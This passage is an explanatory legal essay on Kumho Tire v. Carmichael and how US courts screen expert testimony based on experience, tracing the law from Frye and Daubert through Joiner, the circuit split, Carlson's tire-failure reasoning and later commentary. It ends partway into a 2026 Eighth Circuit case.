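# Kumho Tire and the Screening of Expert Judgment Based on Experience

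## Expert evidence and the testing requirement before 1999

In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the United States Supreme Court held that a trial judge must decide whether any expert's testimony is reliable before a jury may hear it, including testimony based on skill and long practice rather than on science. Lawyers call this duty gatekeeping. The decision settled a disagreement among lower courts that had grown out of a case about scientific evidence six years earlier.

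The disagreement stems from an old problem: some people know things from practice but cannot state a method that anyone else could test. A banker who has lent against farmland for thirty years may price a field well and still be unable to set down the steps. The drafters of the federal rules had such people in mind. Their notes, included in govinfo's *Rules of Evidence*, the government's official printing, list physicians, physicists and architects as experts, then add "skilled" witnesses such as bankers or landowners who testify to land values. Courts lose real knowledge if they exclude all such witnesses, but if they admit them all, they have little protection against confident witnesses who know nothing and can sound much like those who do.

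### What experts may do, and who decides

An ordinary witness may offer an opinion only if it rests on what the witness perceived. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael*, the US government's brief in the case, Waxman, Hunger and colleagues explain that experts have more latitude. Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, lets them base opinions on specialized knowledge. Rule 703 lets them rely on facts learned from other people, even inadmissible ones, if experts in the field reasonably rely on facts of that type. The rule-makers illustrated the difference between lay and expert testimony with an example from a Tennessee case: a lay witness with some experience can testify that a substance looked like blood, but only an expert can testify that bruising around the eyes indicates skull trauma.

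The Supreme Court explained in 1993 that the law grants this latitude on the assumption that an expert's opinion has a reliable basis in the knowledge and experience of the expert's discipline. When an opinion lacks that basis, the latitude is not justified.

The judge decides whether the jury may hear testimony, which is a question of admissibility, and the jury decides how much to believe it, which is a question of weight. A judge who admits an expert has not found that the expert is right, and two experts who contradict each other may both testify. In 1994 a federal appeals court wrote that the requirement of reliability is lower than "the merits standard of correctness," in a passage that the committee later quoted in its notes.

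If the other side objects to an expert, the party offering the expert has the burden of proving to the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements of Rule 702. This standard, called preponderance of the evidence, is met by any probability above one half, and an exact tie goes against the party offering the expert. The Supreme Court applied the standard to preliminary questions of admissibility in 1987, and a 2023 amendment wrote it into the text of the rule. The judge applies it to the rule's requirements, not to the truth of the expert's conclusion. A doctor may therefore testify even if the judge privately gives the doctor's conclusion a forty percent chance of being true, as long as the judge finds it more likely than not that the doctor reached it by reliable means.

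### From general acceptance to falsifiability

For most of the twentieth century, federal judges did not assess the reliability of expert evidence themselves. The standard came from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 murder appeal in the District of Columbia. *Federal Rules of Evidence* (Maddock, 2000) recounts the facts. The defendant had passed a blood pressure test, a forerunner of the polygraph, based on the theory that lying takes a conscious effort that changes blood pressure. His lawyer wanted the scientist who ran the test to testify. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court agreed, because the test had not gained "general acceptance" among authorities in physiology and psychology.

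Most courts adopted *Frye*'s general acceptance test for novel scientific evidence. The test required little of judges, who could "essentially count heads" among the relevant scientists, according to *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the National Academies' reference manual for judges. Maddock, citing the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried, reports that most courts exempted nonscientific expert testimony from *Frye* altogether.

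The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975. The original Rule 702 let a witness qualified "by knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education" testify if specialized knowledge would assist the jury. The rule did not mention general acceptance, and lawyers argued for eighteen years over whether *Frye* still applied.

The Supreme Court addressed the admissibility of scientific expert testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed the published studies and found no sign that the drug caused birth defects in humans. Eight experts for the families disagreed, relying on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the human data. The trial judge excluded the families'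 evidence because scientists did not generally accept those methods as proof of causation.

All nine justices rejected general acceptance as the sole test. They found no trace of it in Rule 702 and thought so rigid a standard at odds with the liberal approach of the rules. The majority then put a new demand in its place, which it drew from the rule's words "scientific" and "knowledge". An assertion counts as scientific knowledge only if it derives from the scientific method, and the trial judge has to make sure that it does. To help, the majority offered what lawyers now call the Daubert factors:

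- whether anyone can test, or has tested, the theory or technique;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards exist to control its use;
- how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

(Some lawyers count four, taking error rate and standards together.) No factor is decisive, and a judge may consider others.

Testing comes first on the list, and the Court said it would ordinarily be a key question. The Court reasoned that scientists generate hypotheses and test them "to see if they can be falsified," an idea associated with the philosopher Karl Popper. A claim is testable in this sense if some possible observation could show it to be false. The claim that Bendectin raises the rate of limb defects is testable because researchers can compare births among women who took the drug with births among women who did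 not. A claim that the drug causes harm no study could detect is not testable. Any result would be consistent with it, so no result could support it.

Falsifiability is also a practical criterion for a judge without scientific training, who cannot redo the pharmacology but can ask whether the claim has ever been put to a test that it might have failed, and what the result was. The rule-makers, in their notes on govinfo, later described the alternative as "a subjective, conclusory approach that cannot reasonably be assessed for reliability."

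The Daubert factors assume that a witness has a theory or technique and can state it clearly enough for someone to test. An epidemiologist can do this, but a banker estimating the price of a field perhaps cannot, and the majority did not discuss witnesses like him. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who joined only part of the opinion, asked whether the factors would apply to nonscientific experts and complained that the majority was turning trial judges into "amateur scientists".

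The majority also observed that cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions are the traditional means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". Some readers concluded that shaky expert testimony should go to the jury, with reliability treated as a matter of weight. The National Academies call this a mistake, and the wording supports them, because the remedies are for testimony that is already admissible. When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the judges excluded the families' experts again. The experts had done their causation research for the lawsuit, had not published it and had not explained their method. The court therefore had only their qualifications, their conclusions and "their assurances of reliability", which it held were not enough.

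### Joiner and the analytical gap

The *Daubert* majority had told judges to look only at an expert's principles and methods, never at the conclusions. The U.S. Supreme Court soon qualified that instruction in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, repaired transformers with his hands and arms in the cooling fluid. Some of the fluid contained PCBs, industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned in 1978. Joiner, who had smoked for about eight years, developed small-cell lung cancer, and his experts proposed to testify that PCBs had helped cause it.

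The experts' evidence was only distantly related to Joiner's case. In the animal studies, researchers had injected infant mice with massive, concentrated doses of PCBs, and the mice developed a different kind of cancer from Joiner's. The experts also relied on four studies of people. In the first, researchers found more lung cancer deaths than expected among workers at an Italian capacitor plant but declined to link them to exposure there. The second found an increase at a Monsanto plant that was not statistically significant. The third was about exposure to a mineral oil and did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

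The trial judge excluded the experts, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her ruling. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that experts commonly extrapolate from data, but that no rule requires a judge to admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert." *Ipse dixit*, Latin for "he himself said it", means an assertion supported only by the speaker's authority. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered." So even when the method is sound and the data are genuine, the judge may examine the step from the data to the conclusion, where a practised expert is most likely to rely on judgment.

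Justice Stevens refused to join this part of the opinion. Joiner's experts had weighed all of the evidence together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, and had not claimed that any single study proved their case. The trial judge had taken the studies one at a time and found each insufficient. One of the experts, the toxicologist Daniel Teitelbaum, had said in a deposition that no study answers the patient's question, so "I have to put them all together in my mind". Stevens did not think this unscientific. His objection has some force, since showing that each study is weak does not show that the evidence as a whole is weak. The majority did hold that the trial judge could find the studies insufficient "individually or in combination", but it argued the first point at length and the second hardly at all. But Teitelbaum's description gives a judge nothing to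 check, and if the method it describes were sufficient, every qualified toxicologist's testimony would be admitted.

The justices unanimously held that appeals courts should review such rulings for abuse of discretion. Under this standard, an appeals court reverses only if the trial judge's ruling was clearly unreasonable or rested on a legal error, even if it would have ruled differently itself. Two trial judges can therefore rule in opposite ways on the same witness and both be upheld. The appeals court in *Joiner* had reviewed the exclusion of experts more strictly than their admission, and the Supreme Court rejected that approach.

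In *Taylor v. Cooper Tire and Rubber Co* (1997), decided the same month, a specialist in the failure of materials, particularly metals, proposed to testify that a manufacturing defect had caused a blowout. He had looked at the tire and taken some photographs. When the trial judge asked whether he had checked for an impact with an object on the road, he replied that he had not considered it because he had seen no damage from the outside. The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for several western and plains states, upheld his exclusion and said it would also have upheld a decision to let him testify.

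### The split over experience

The Court explained in a footnote in *Daubert* that it had discussed only scientific testimony because that was what the experts in the case offered. Appeals courts then had to decide how to treat experts whose testimony was not scientific.

The Tenth Circuit's *Compton v. Subaru of America, Inc* (1996) became the leading case for exempting experience-based testimony from the testing requirement. A Subaru station wagon carrying five teenagers rolled over in Kansas, and its roof came down on Steven Compton, leaving him quadriplegic. His design expert, the engineer Larry Bihlmeyer, testified that the roof should crush by no more than two or three inches and leave 33 inches of headroom after an accident at 50 miles per hour. He drew these figures from hundreds of wrecked vehicles he had measured and from various papers and proposed standards, several of which nobody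 had adopted. The roof would have had to bear average forces of 48,000 to 71,000 pounds, which the trial judge thought more suitable for "a Sherman tank". The judge admitted the testimony anyway, and the jury's verdict cost the manufacturer and distributor about $6.6 million.

The Tenth Circuit affirmed. It held that the Daubert factors are unwarranted where testimony rests solely on experience or training, and that Bihlmeyer had relied on general engineering principles and 22 years of practice, not on any particular technique. The trial judge still had to make a preliminary finding under Rule 702, as *On the Admissibility of Expert Testimony in Kansas* notes. Compton's lawyers reasonably argued that peer review and error rates have little bearing on everyday engineering testimony. But Bihlmeyer's claim was about how a steel roof behaves under load, which an engineer can test. Maddock records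 that Bihlmeyer had never taken part in a rollover test, and the exemption meant he did not have to show that his claim had been tested.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the opposite view a year later. Eugene Watkins, a gravel plant superintendent, had died when a wire rope snapped and a conveyor built in 1943 fell on him. His widow's expert, a civil engineer named Marcus Williams, proposed five safer designs, including a second rope and a locking bar. Williams had made no drawings, run no tests and never asked to see the rope. He formed his opinion in a day and threw away whatever calculations he made because he did not consider them important. The widow's lawyers argued that *Daubert* did not apply to his testimony because he was merely applying experience and common engineering principles.

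In *Watkins v. Telsmith, Inc.* (1997), Judge Edith Jones rejected the argument. She thought it "exactly backwards" that experts who rely on general principles and practical experience might escape screening simply by saying they had used no particular method. Under such a rule, she observed, an opinion with less factual support would have a better chance of being admitted. She also doubted that courts could draw the line in *Compton*, because anyone who proposes an alternative design is proposing a different method of building the product. Jones followed appeals courts in Chicago and St. Louis, which had already applied *Daubert* to engineers, but she allowed that not every factor would fit every expert.

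Her point about incentives is hard to answer. But *Watkins* was an easy case. Williams's profession has a method, and he conceded on the stand that testing is part of design, so the court only had to hold him to it. Other witnesses work in occupations with no such procedure, like the police officer who explains how drug traffickers work. The Ninth Circuit had exempted testimony of that kind from the Daubert factors, and Jones disregarded those rulings as "not particularly relevant" to engineering.

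By Maddock's count, roughly half of the federal appeals courts shared the Tenth Circuit's view. A plaintiff with a doubtful expert therefore had reason to file in one of those circuits, or to present the witness as someone with practical experience rather than a scientist. In 1997 the Eleventh Circuit took the same view as the Tenth in a suit over a failed minivan tire, ruling that *Daubert* did not apply to the family's tire analyst because the analyst relied on experience. The manufacturer appealed, and the Supreme Court took the case.

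## What the Supreme Court decided in Kumho Tire

### The accident and the tire

On July 6, 1993, Patrick Carmichael was driving his family south on Interstate 65 in Baldwin County, Alabama, when the right rear tire of their minivan failed. The van overturned and threw out six of its eight occupants. Janice Horn died of her injuries, and the other seven were injured but survived.

Carmichael had owned the van for about two months. He had bought it used and "as is" from a dealer in Washington state, with 88,997 miles on the odometer, and had driven it another 7,011 miles. The tire was already on the van when he bought it. According to the trial judge, Butler (1996), in *Carmichael v. Samyang Tires, Inc*, Kumho had made the tire in South Korea early in 1988, but nobody could establish when it was put on the van or how far it had run. Its tread, about 11/32 of an inch deep when new, had worn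 to 3/32 in some places and to nothing in others. It also had badly repaired punctures.

The Carmichael family sued Kumho and the companies that distributed its tires. (The early rulings carry the name of Samyang, a company that had merged into Kumho in 1984.) Under Alabama law an accident alone does not prove a defect, so the plaintiff has to offer affirmative evidence of one, which ordinarily takes an expert. The Carmichaels had only one expert, so their suit depended on whether the judge would let him testify.

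A consultant named George Edwards examined the tire and blamed a defect, but he became too ill to testify and passed the case to an employee, Dennis Carlson. Carlson had two degrees in mechanical engineering, had worked at Michelin for ten years, and had consulted on tire failures for several more. He studied Edwards's photographs, adopted Edwards's report almost word for word, and first saw the tire itself on the morning of his deposition.

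### How Carlson reasoned

The body of a steel-belted radial tire, called the carcass, is made of layers of flexible cord. Steel belts lie over the carcass, the tread lies over the belts, and rubber bonds them all together. Loops of steel wire, called beads, hold the cords at the tire's inner edges and sit against the wheel. The Supreme Court accepted that the tread of the Carmichaels' tire had separated from the carcass before the accident and that this caused the blowout. It also accepted that a carcass should stay bound to the tread for a significant time even after the tread has worn away.

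The dispute was about why the tread had separated. A driver can cause a separation by running a tire with too little air or too much load. Engineers call this overdeflection, and the heat it generates can undo the bond between tread and carcass. Carlson reasoned as follows:

1. If overdeflection did not cause a separation, the cause is ordinarily a defect in manufacture or design.
2. Overdeflection severe enough to cause a separation leaves physical signs. He looked for four: more tread wear on the shoulder of the tire than at its center, a groove where the beads have pressed too hard against the wheel, deteriorated or discolored sidewalls, and marks from the rim flange, the part of the wheel that rests against the tire's side.
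3. If a tire shows fewer than two of these signs, and nothing points to a rarer cause, a defect caused the separation.
4. This tire showed fewer than two, so a defect caused its separation.

Carlson was arguing by elimination. He testified that tires fail because of abuse or defects, and "besides nuclear war that's about all there is." Butler did not object to elimination itself, as long as the expert has a valid way to rule out each alternative. But Carlson had found no positive evidence of a defect, so his conclusion could be no more reliable than his ability to recognize an overdeflected tire.

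An invented example shows how much the accuracy of Carlson's rule depends on that ability. Suppose that overdeflection ruined 80 out of 100 separated tires, defects ruined the other 20, and every defective tire shows fewer than two of the signs. If one overdeflected tire in five also shows fewer than two, Carlson would blame a defect for 36 tires and be wrong about 16 of them. If only one in forty does, he would blame a defect for 22 and be wrong about two. Carlson could not say which case was closer to the truth. He testified repeatedly that he did not know his error rate, and he did not know whether his earlier analyses of failed tires had been correct.

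Carlson's rule was hard to apply to this tire. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, listed what Carlson had conceded: somewhat greater wear on the shoulder, some bead groove, some discoloration, a few marks from the rim flange, and the badly filled punctures, which can also produce heat and lead to separation. The tire therefore had traces of all four signs, but Carlson dismissed each as insignificant. He said, for instance, that the extra shoulder wear was mainly on one shoulder, and that overdeflection would have worn both equally. But the opposing expert's measurements, which apparently nobody disputed, seemed to show greater wear on both.

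So Carlson counted only the signs he considered significant. An expert can apply the "two out of four" rule to a tire like this one only after deciding by eye and touch which marks matter. Breyer pointed out that Carlson's argument therefore needed an unstated premise, that his inspection could show that nobody had abused the tire even though it bore some of the marks of abuse.

Carlson's testimony gave the judge reasons to doubt that premise. He could not say whether the tire had run more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. He could vouch for only about 6,000, less than the Carmichaels alone had driven on it. Breyer thought a judge could reasonably wonder how an inspection that could not distinguish 10,000 miles from 50,000 could be precise enough to interpret small differences in wear between shoulder and center. Estimating mileage and spotting abuse both require judging tread wear.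 Someone could be bad at the first and good at the second, so the comparison is not conclusive, but Carlson offered nothing to show that he was better at spotting abuse.

He was no more convincing about the bead groove. He said that most tires have some grooving, and that to know whether a groove is abnormal he would ideally look at many similar tires, which he had not done. His signed report, written before he testified, had not used the two-out-of-four rule. It ruled out overloading and underinflation only because the rim flange marks were normal. When a lawyer suggested that the whole analysis came down to the subjective opinion of whoever performed it, Carlson replied that "it's subjective if you have the knowledge and experience to analyze those factors." He presumably meant that an experienced person's subjective judgment can be a good one. That may be true, but a judge cannot tell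 from his answer whether Carlson had enough experience.

### The rulings below

Butler excluded Carlson's testimony in April 1996. He held no hearing, but he had reviewed about 520 pages of Carlson's testimony in the case and another 670 from a different one. He found that none of the Daubert factors favored Carlson. Carlson could not name a test that would confirm or refute his reading of the tire, a publication that discussed his technique, or an error rate. On general acceptance, he said only that he had read many depositions by other tire experts.

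The family's lawyers answered that *Daubert* did not apply because Carlson was offering a "technical analysis" rather than science. Butler called this argument meritless because Carlson was applying physics, chemistry and mechanical engineering. Without Carlson's testimony, the family had no evidence of a defect, so Butler dismissed the suit.

The family asked Butler to reconsider, complaining that he had used the factors as a rigid checklist. In June he agreed that the factors were only illustrative and that other considerations might favor a witness, but he had found none and the parties had suggested none. He also conceded that experts may widely accept visual inspection for some purposes. He was concerned about how Carlson drew his conclusion from what he saw. Waxman and colleagues, in the government's brief, stress that Butler had not judged whether that conclusion was valid. They also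 note that the family's lawyers, in asking for reconsideration, had described Carlson's techniques as "refutable", peer-reviewed and widely accepted. This made it awkward for the lawyers to claim that the factors could not apply to him.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed in December 1997. Writing for the court in *Carmichael v. Samyang Tire, Inc*, Birch (1997) distinguished experts who apply scientific principles from experts who rely on skill or experience. He borrowed an illustration from another appeals court. An aeronautical engineer who had never seen a bumblebee could explain to a jury how it flies, and a beekeeper with no scientific training who had watched many bumblebees could testify that they always take off into the wind. Birch added the example of a mechanic who can tell from the burns on a spark plug whether it wore out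 normally or was defective, without knowing the physics. He decided that Carlson resembled the beekeeper, since Carlson claimed no theory of physics or chemistry and relied on years of looking at "the mangled carcasses of blown-out tires". Birch therefore concluded that Butler had made a legal error in applying *Daubert*.

Birch left Butler to decide whether the testimony was reliable enough to assist a jury, rather than ordering him to admit it. Birch described several of Kumho's criticisms as "potentially troubling", including that Carlson had given his opinion before he inspected the tire. The two judges agreed that Carlson's testimony had to be screened but disagreed about which questions the trial judge could ask.

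The comparison with the beekeeper is less apt than it seems. Waxman and colleagues observed that the beekeeper reports a regularity in how bees behave and would need some further method to say what causes it, whereas Carlson was testifying about a cause. The beekeeper can also discover his mistakes, because if he is wrong about the wind he will sooner or later watch a bee take off the other way. Carlson had examined many ruined tires, but by his own account he had not found out whether he had judged them correctly. A judge can still check a witness who lacks a theory. Waxman and colleagues pointed out that ordinary repair manuals illustrate the patterns of spark plug wear, so a judge could ask whether such manuals support the mechanic's reading.

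### Why the duty covers every expert

By the time the justices heard the case in December 1998, both sides agreed that trial judges must screen all experts. Kumho had asked only whether a judge "may" consider the Daubert factors when the expert is an engineer. Breyer nevertheless gave three reasons for extending the screening duty to every kind of expertise, and this part of his opinion was unanimous.

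Justice Breyer began with the text of Rule 702, which then allowed testimony on "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge". In *Daubert* the Court had tied reliability to the word "knowledge", not to any of the adjectives, so the requirement also covers technical knowledge and other specialized knowledge, such as a beekeeper's. This reading is persuasive, but it does not tell a judge what reliability consists of when a witness has no hypothesis to test. The *Daubert* majority had derived its emphasis on scientific method, and so on testing, from the adjective "scientific", which does not apply to every expert.

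Breyer's next reason was that the rules give every expert, not only scientists, more latitude than other witnesses. That latitude assumes the expert's opinion has a reliable basis, so he reasoned that courts need to check the assumption in every discipline. Carlson, for example, had formed an opinion about the tire's history from another man's photographs, and an ordinary witness could not have given the jury such an opinion.

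The remaining reason was practical. Breyer doubted that judges could apply a rule that required them to tell science from skill, because engineering rests on science and scientists depend on observation and well-engineered machinery. The history of the case supports him, since Butler and Birch classified the same witness's testimony in opposite ways. Birch's test also depended heavily on what the witness claimed to rely on, which the witness and his lawyers can control. Birch seems to have seen this danger, because he warned in a footnote that the trial judge could take "remedial measures" if the family's lawyers called the testimony scientific in front of a jury.

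Breyer also saw no need for the distinction. He quoted Learned Hand, later a federal judge, who wrote in 1901 that experts draw on "general truths derived from ... specialized experience". Jurors lack that experience, whether it comes from a laboratory or a repair shop, so they need the same protection in both cases.

### What a trial judge may ask

The Court answered yes to the question Kumho had asked, emphasizing the word "may". A judge may use the Daubert factors where they are reasonable measures of a witness's reliability. The Court would "neither rule out, nor rule in, for all cases and for all time" any of the factors, and it declined to say which factors apply to which types of expert. It agreed with the government that their relevance depends on the issue, the expert's particular expertise and the subject of the testimony. A judge might ask how often an engineer's experience-based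 method has produced wrong answers, or whether other engineers accept it. But a lack of peer review may be uninformative, even for scientific testimony, if no one was interested enough in the question to publish on it.

The justices had tried out more extreme positions at oral argument. The official transcript, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd., et al. v. Patrick Carmichael, etc., et al* (1998), records Kumho's lawyer, Joseph Babington, arguing that the factors are always relevant. Breyer gave him the example of a painting expert who calls the color on a canvas deep magenta and, when asked how he knows, says he has looked at 50,000 paintings. Breyer suggested that the factors have no bearing on such a witness. Justice Antonin Scalia then asked Babington whether it would not be relevant if someone had tested the judgment of another witness with a similar claim.

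Scalia had the stronger argument in this exchange. The painting expert may have no theory of magenta to publish, but he can still be right or wrong about a color. Breyer's opinion later moved partway toward Scalia's point by allowing a judge to put some of the *Daubert* questions even to a witness whose skill comes purely from experience, such as a perfume tester. It does not go as far as Babington wanted, and it also lets a judge decide that a particular factor is irrelevant.

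In *The Supreme Court's Trilogy on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, a chapter in an earlier edition of the judges' reference manual, Berger notes that the Court changed its emphasis in *Kumho Tire*. It no longer singled out testing, as it had in *Daubert*, and it seemed more interested in the circumstances of each case than in theories of knowledge. Berger thinks this flexibility is faithful to what the drafters of the federal rules intended. It also left judges with less guidance than some had hoped for.

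The Court then gave trial judges more discretion. Under *Joiner*, appeals courts already had to defer to a trial judge's ruling on whether an expert is reliable. *Kumho Tire* extended the same deference to the judge's choice of how to assess reliability, including which factors to use and whether to hold a hearing. The Court held that Birch was wrong to treat the use of the factors as a question of law on which he owed Butler no deference. Breyer reasoned that a judge must be able to skip needless proceedings when an expert's methods are "properly taken for granted", and to demand more when there is cause for doubt.

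This makes rulings even harder to predict, since trial judges may now differ over which questions to ask as well as how to answer them. Waxman and colleagues argued that abuse-of-discretion review still constrains trial judges, because a judge abuses discretion by failing to exercise it, using inappropriate criteria or going outside the range of permissible choices.

### The same level of intellectual rigor

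The Court declined to prescribe the questions a trial judge should ask, but it described their purpose. The judge must make certain that an expert "employs in the courtroom the same level of intellectual ..." as experts in the field employ in ordinary practice, whether the testimony rests on professional studies or personal experience. The National Academies call this the "bottom-line standard" for nonscientific testimony.

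Berger traces the phrase to Richard Posner, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago. In one of his cases, a heavy smoker with serious heart disease had put on a nicotine patch, kept smoking, and suffered a heart attack on the third day. The smoker's expert, Harry Fozzard, was a distinguished cardiologist who headed a department at the University of Chicago. Fozzard believed that the patch had brought on the attack, but he did not explain how a nicotine overdose could do that, and he cited no literature in which anyone had identified and tested such an effect. Posner thought the idea deserved attention coming from such a man, but he upheld its exclusion as "scientific guesswork, even of the inspired sort", because Fozzard's eminence did not make up for the missing explanation.

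Breyer applied the same idea to Carlson. He wrote that nobody had argued that Carlson, if he still worked at Michelin, would have reported a similar tire to the company as defective on the same grounds. A judge who knows nothing about tires can still ask whether a witness would use the same method for an employer who needed the right answer as he did for the lawsuit. Carlson had partly answered that question himself when he said that a proper judgment about bead grooves would ideally involve looking at many similar tires.

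The Court accepted that qualified experts can often identify abuse by looking at and feeling a tire. The issue was whether Carlson could do so reliably for this tire, using his rule and relying on such slight differences. The Court found no sign that others in the industry used the two-out-of-four rule or normally drew such fine distinctions. Although tire testing is common, nobody had cited an article that validated the approach. Breyer concluded that the testimony fell outside the range where experts might reasonably differ and a jury should choose between them.

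Berger argues convincingly that the Court's emphasis on the practice of the field was not a return to *Frye* and its test of general acceptance, as some lawyers thought. If acceptance had been enough, the Court could have stopped after noting that nobody in the industry used Carlson's rule. Instead, it discussed tread depth and bead grooves for pages and included a drawing of a tire. The two standards can also give different results, because an expert may carelessly use a technique that everyone accepts, such as visual inspection.

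At the start of the oral argument, Justice Anthony Kennedy had raised the difficulty that Kumho's own expert seemed to have relied on the same kinds of marks as Carlson. Babington replied that the two men had gathered similar evidence but reasoned from it differently, and that the defense expert had considered all of the evidence on the tire instead of merely eliminating signs of abuse. Birch had been less sure, remarking that many of the criticisms of Carlson might apply to the defense expert too. That possibility did not affect the result, because the Carmichaels had to prove a defect and Kumho did not have to prove abuse. But a comparison with the field's ordinary practice is only as reliable as the judge's information about that practice, and the record in *Kumho Tire* contained little such information.

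Lawyers can also dispute which field is the relevant one. Schachtman Law's *The Standard of Appellate Review for Rule 702 Decisions*, a lawyer's commentary, notes this ambiguity in the standard and mentions physicians, whose traditional training did not include statistics. A doctor who testifies that a drug causes a disease might be compared with other doctors or with epidemiologists, and might pass one comparison and fail the other. The choice also mattered in *Kumho Tire*. If Carlson's field was tire engineering, his work had to be compared with work at a company like Michelin. If his field was testifying about failed tires, the depositions he had read were evidence that his peers worked as he did. Breyer used the industry as the comparison. A standard based on the habits of paid witnesses would have been circular, since any practice common among them would have passed.

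A harder problem arises when the whole field is unsound. An astrologer may cast a horoscope for a trial as carefully as astrologers do for their clients. If rigor meant only consistency with the field's own practice, the judge would have to admit the horoscope. The Court plainly did not intend this. Elsewhere in the opinion, Breyer wrote that general acceptance does not show reliability where the discipline itself lacks it, citing the "so-called generally accepted principles of astrology or necromancy". Together, the two passages most naturally mean that matching the field's rigor is necessary but not sufficient. The judge must also have grounds to think that people in the field, working at their usual standard, tend to get the right answer. Waxman and colleagues had likewise listed the unreliability of a whole discipline among the things a judge might consider.

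But the Court did not explain how a judge could tell that a field is unsound. Astrology is an easy example because the judge already disbelieves it. The difficult fields are respectable ones whose members have training, standards and colleagues who agree with them, but seldom learn whether they were right. The Court mentioned handwriting analysis alongside land valuation and farming practices as kinds of expertise, but did not ask whether practitioners of each could do what they claimed. A judge cannot answer that question by asking the practitioners, because their agreement may not show that they are right. Berger lists the reliability of an expert's field among the issues that remained after the decision.

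### The separate opinions and the limits of the ruling

Scalia joined all of Breyer's opinion and added a short concurrence, which Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas joined. He wrote that trial judges could use their discretion to choose among reasonable ways of excluding "expertise that is *fausse* and science that is junky" (*fausse* is French for false), but not to abandon the task or do it inadequately. The Daubert factors were "not holy writ", but failing to apply one of them might be unreasonable in a particular case, and an appeals court could then reverse. On this view, a judge who could easily find out how often an expert errs but does not ask may have committed an error. Breyer's opinion is consistent with that conclusion but does not state it.

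Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the legal rule but dissented from the outcome. The Court had taken the case to decide whether a judge may use the factors. After answering that question, he thought, it should have sent the case back to the Eleventh Circuit to decide from the record whether Butler had abused his discretion. He considered it unfair to litigants for the Court to decide questions that the petition had not raised. He did not defend Carlson, and he called the majority's factual analysis "well-reasoned". His procedural objection had some merit, but without the majority's discussion of the tire Carlson examined, lower courts would have had a flexible rule and no example of its use, which was roughly their position after *Daubert*.

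The decision gave neither camp in the earlier split everything it wanted. The Court did not require every expert to make a testable claim, but it did require testimony based on experience to be reliable. Breyer wrote that "no one denies" that an expert may draw a conclusion from observations based on extensive and specialized experience. Babington himself had accepted that a witness might fail all of the Daubert factors and still testify if the opinion had some other objective support. Carlson's testimony was excluded because it satisfied neither the Daubert factors nor "any other set of reasonable reliability criteria", and his years at Michelin did not make up for that.

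The Court also did not find that the tire was sound or that Carlson was unqualified. Butler had assumed that Carlson was qualified, and the Supreme Court recited his credentials without questioning them. The ruling applied to his opinion about one tire, and he continued to work as an expert witness. In *Davenport v. Goodyear Dunlop Tires North America LTD et al*, a suit filed in 2015 after an accident in a Ford Explorer, Goodyear moved to exclude him, and a federal judge granted the motion only in part.

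## Fixing the exact claim and choosing the questions to ask

One court could exclude Carlson and another could later hear him because a trial judge rules on a particular opinion, not on a witness's whole career or profession. The judge must therefore first determine exactly what the expert claims to know.

### The task at hand

The Carmichaels' lawyers had described Carlson's claim broadly, as the inspection of tires by sight and touch. The Supreme Court did not object to that method in general, but it held that the question for the trial judge "was specific, not general." The judge had to decide whether Carlson could use the method, with his own rule, to explain why this tire failed.

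In *Preliminary Thoughts on a Functional Taxonomy of Expertise for the Post-Kumho World* (2000), the law professor D. Michael Risinger identifies two important principles in the decision. One is that a judge must assess reliability for the particular "task at hand", because a discipline that is reliable on average may be unreliable for the job the expert is doing in court.

Suppose an engineer examines 100 failed tires, of which 90 show plain signs of what went wrong and 10 are old, worn tires with faint signs. If he is right about all of the 90 and half of the 10, he is right 95 percent of the time overall but no more accurate than a coin toss on the worn tires. A judge who asks only about tire inspection in general will be impressed by the 95 percent, even if the tire in the case is old and worn.

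Denbeaux and Risinger, in *Kumho Tire and Expert Reliability*, turn the principle into a procedure with four questions:

1. What issue does the jury have to decide?
2. What exactly does the expert claim to be able to do?
3. What information bears on whether the expert can do it?
4. How reliable must the expert be for this legal purpose?

When the dispute is about a drug, the claim is fairly easy to define. In a birth defect case, the useful question is how much this drug, at the dose this mother took, raises the risk of this kind of defect, not whether swallowing chemicals can cause birth defects. Claims based on experience are harder to define. Carlson claimed both that his rule distinguished defective tires from abused ones and that he could tell by eye which marks were significant enough to count. Denbeaux and Risinger compare him to a cook whose recipes call for "a significant amount"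 of an ingredient. Anyone relying on his conclusion needs one reason to trust the rule and another to trust his judgment in applying it.

Courts' treatment of bite marks shows what can happen when judges state the claim too broadly. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court approved testimony matching a defendant's teeth to a bite. The mark was unusually clear and the teeth unusually distinctive, and the court conceded that there was "no established science" of identifying people from bite marks. Later courts cited *Marx* as if it had approved the whole field. An Illinois court relied on it in part the next year, in *People v. Milone*, although the mark was much less clear and four forensic dentists had testified that such an identification was unreliable. Milone served almost twenty years in prison and maintained his innocence after his release. A serial killer confessed to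 the murder several times, and at least one forensic dentist thought that man's teeth matched the marks as well as Milone's did. If the Illinois judges had asked whether a dentist can identify someone from a mark like the one in their case, *Marx* would have been almost no help.

### A detective's experience

The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Antonio Dixson* (2026) concerned a witness who had experience but no formal method. The court hears federal appeals from Missouri and several neighboring states. A jury convicted Dixson of five firearm offenses and two counts of possessing drugs with intent to distribute them, and the trial judge sentenced him to 168 months in prison. The main dispute was whether the drugs and other items the police seized proved that he was selling drugs or only using them.

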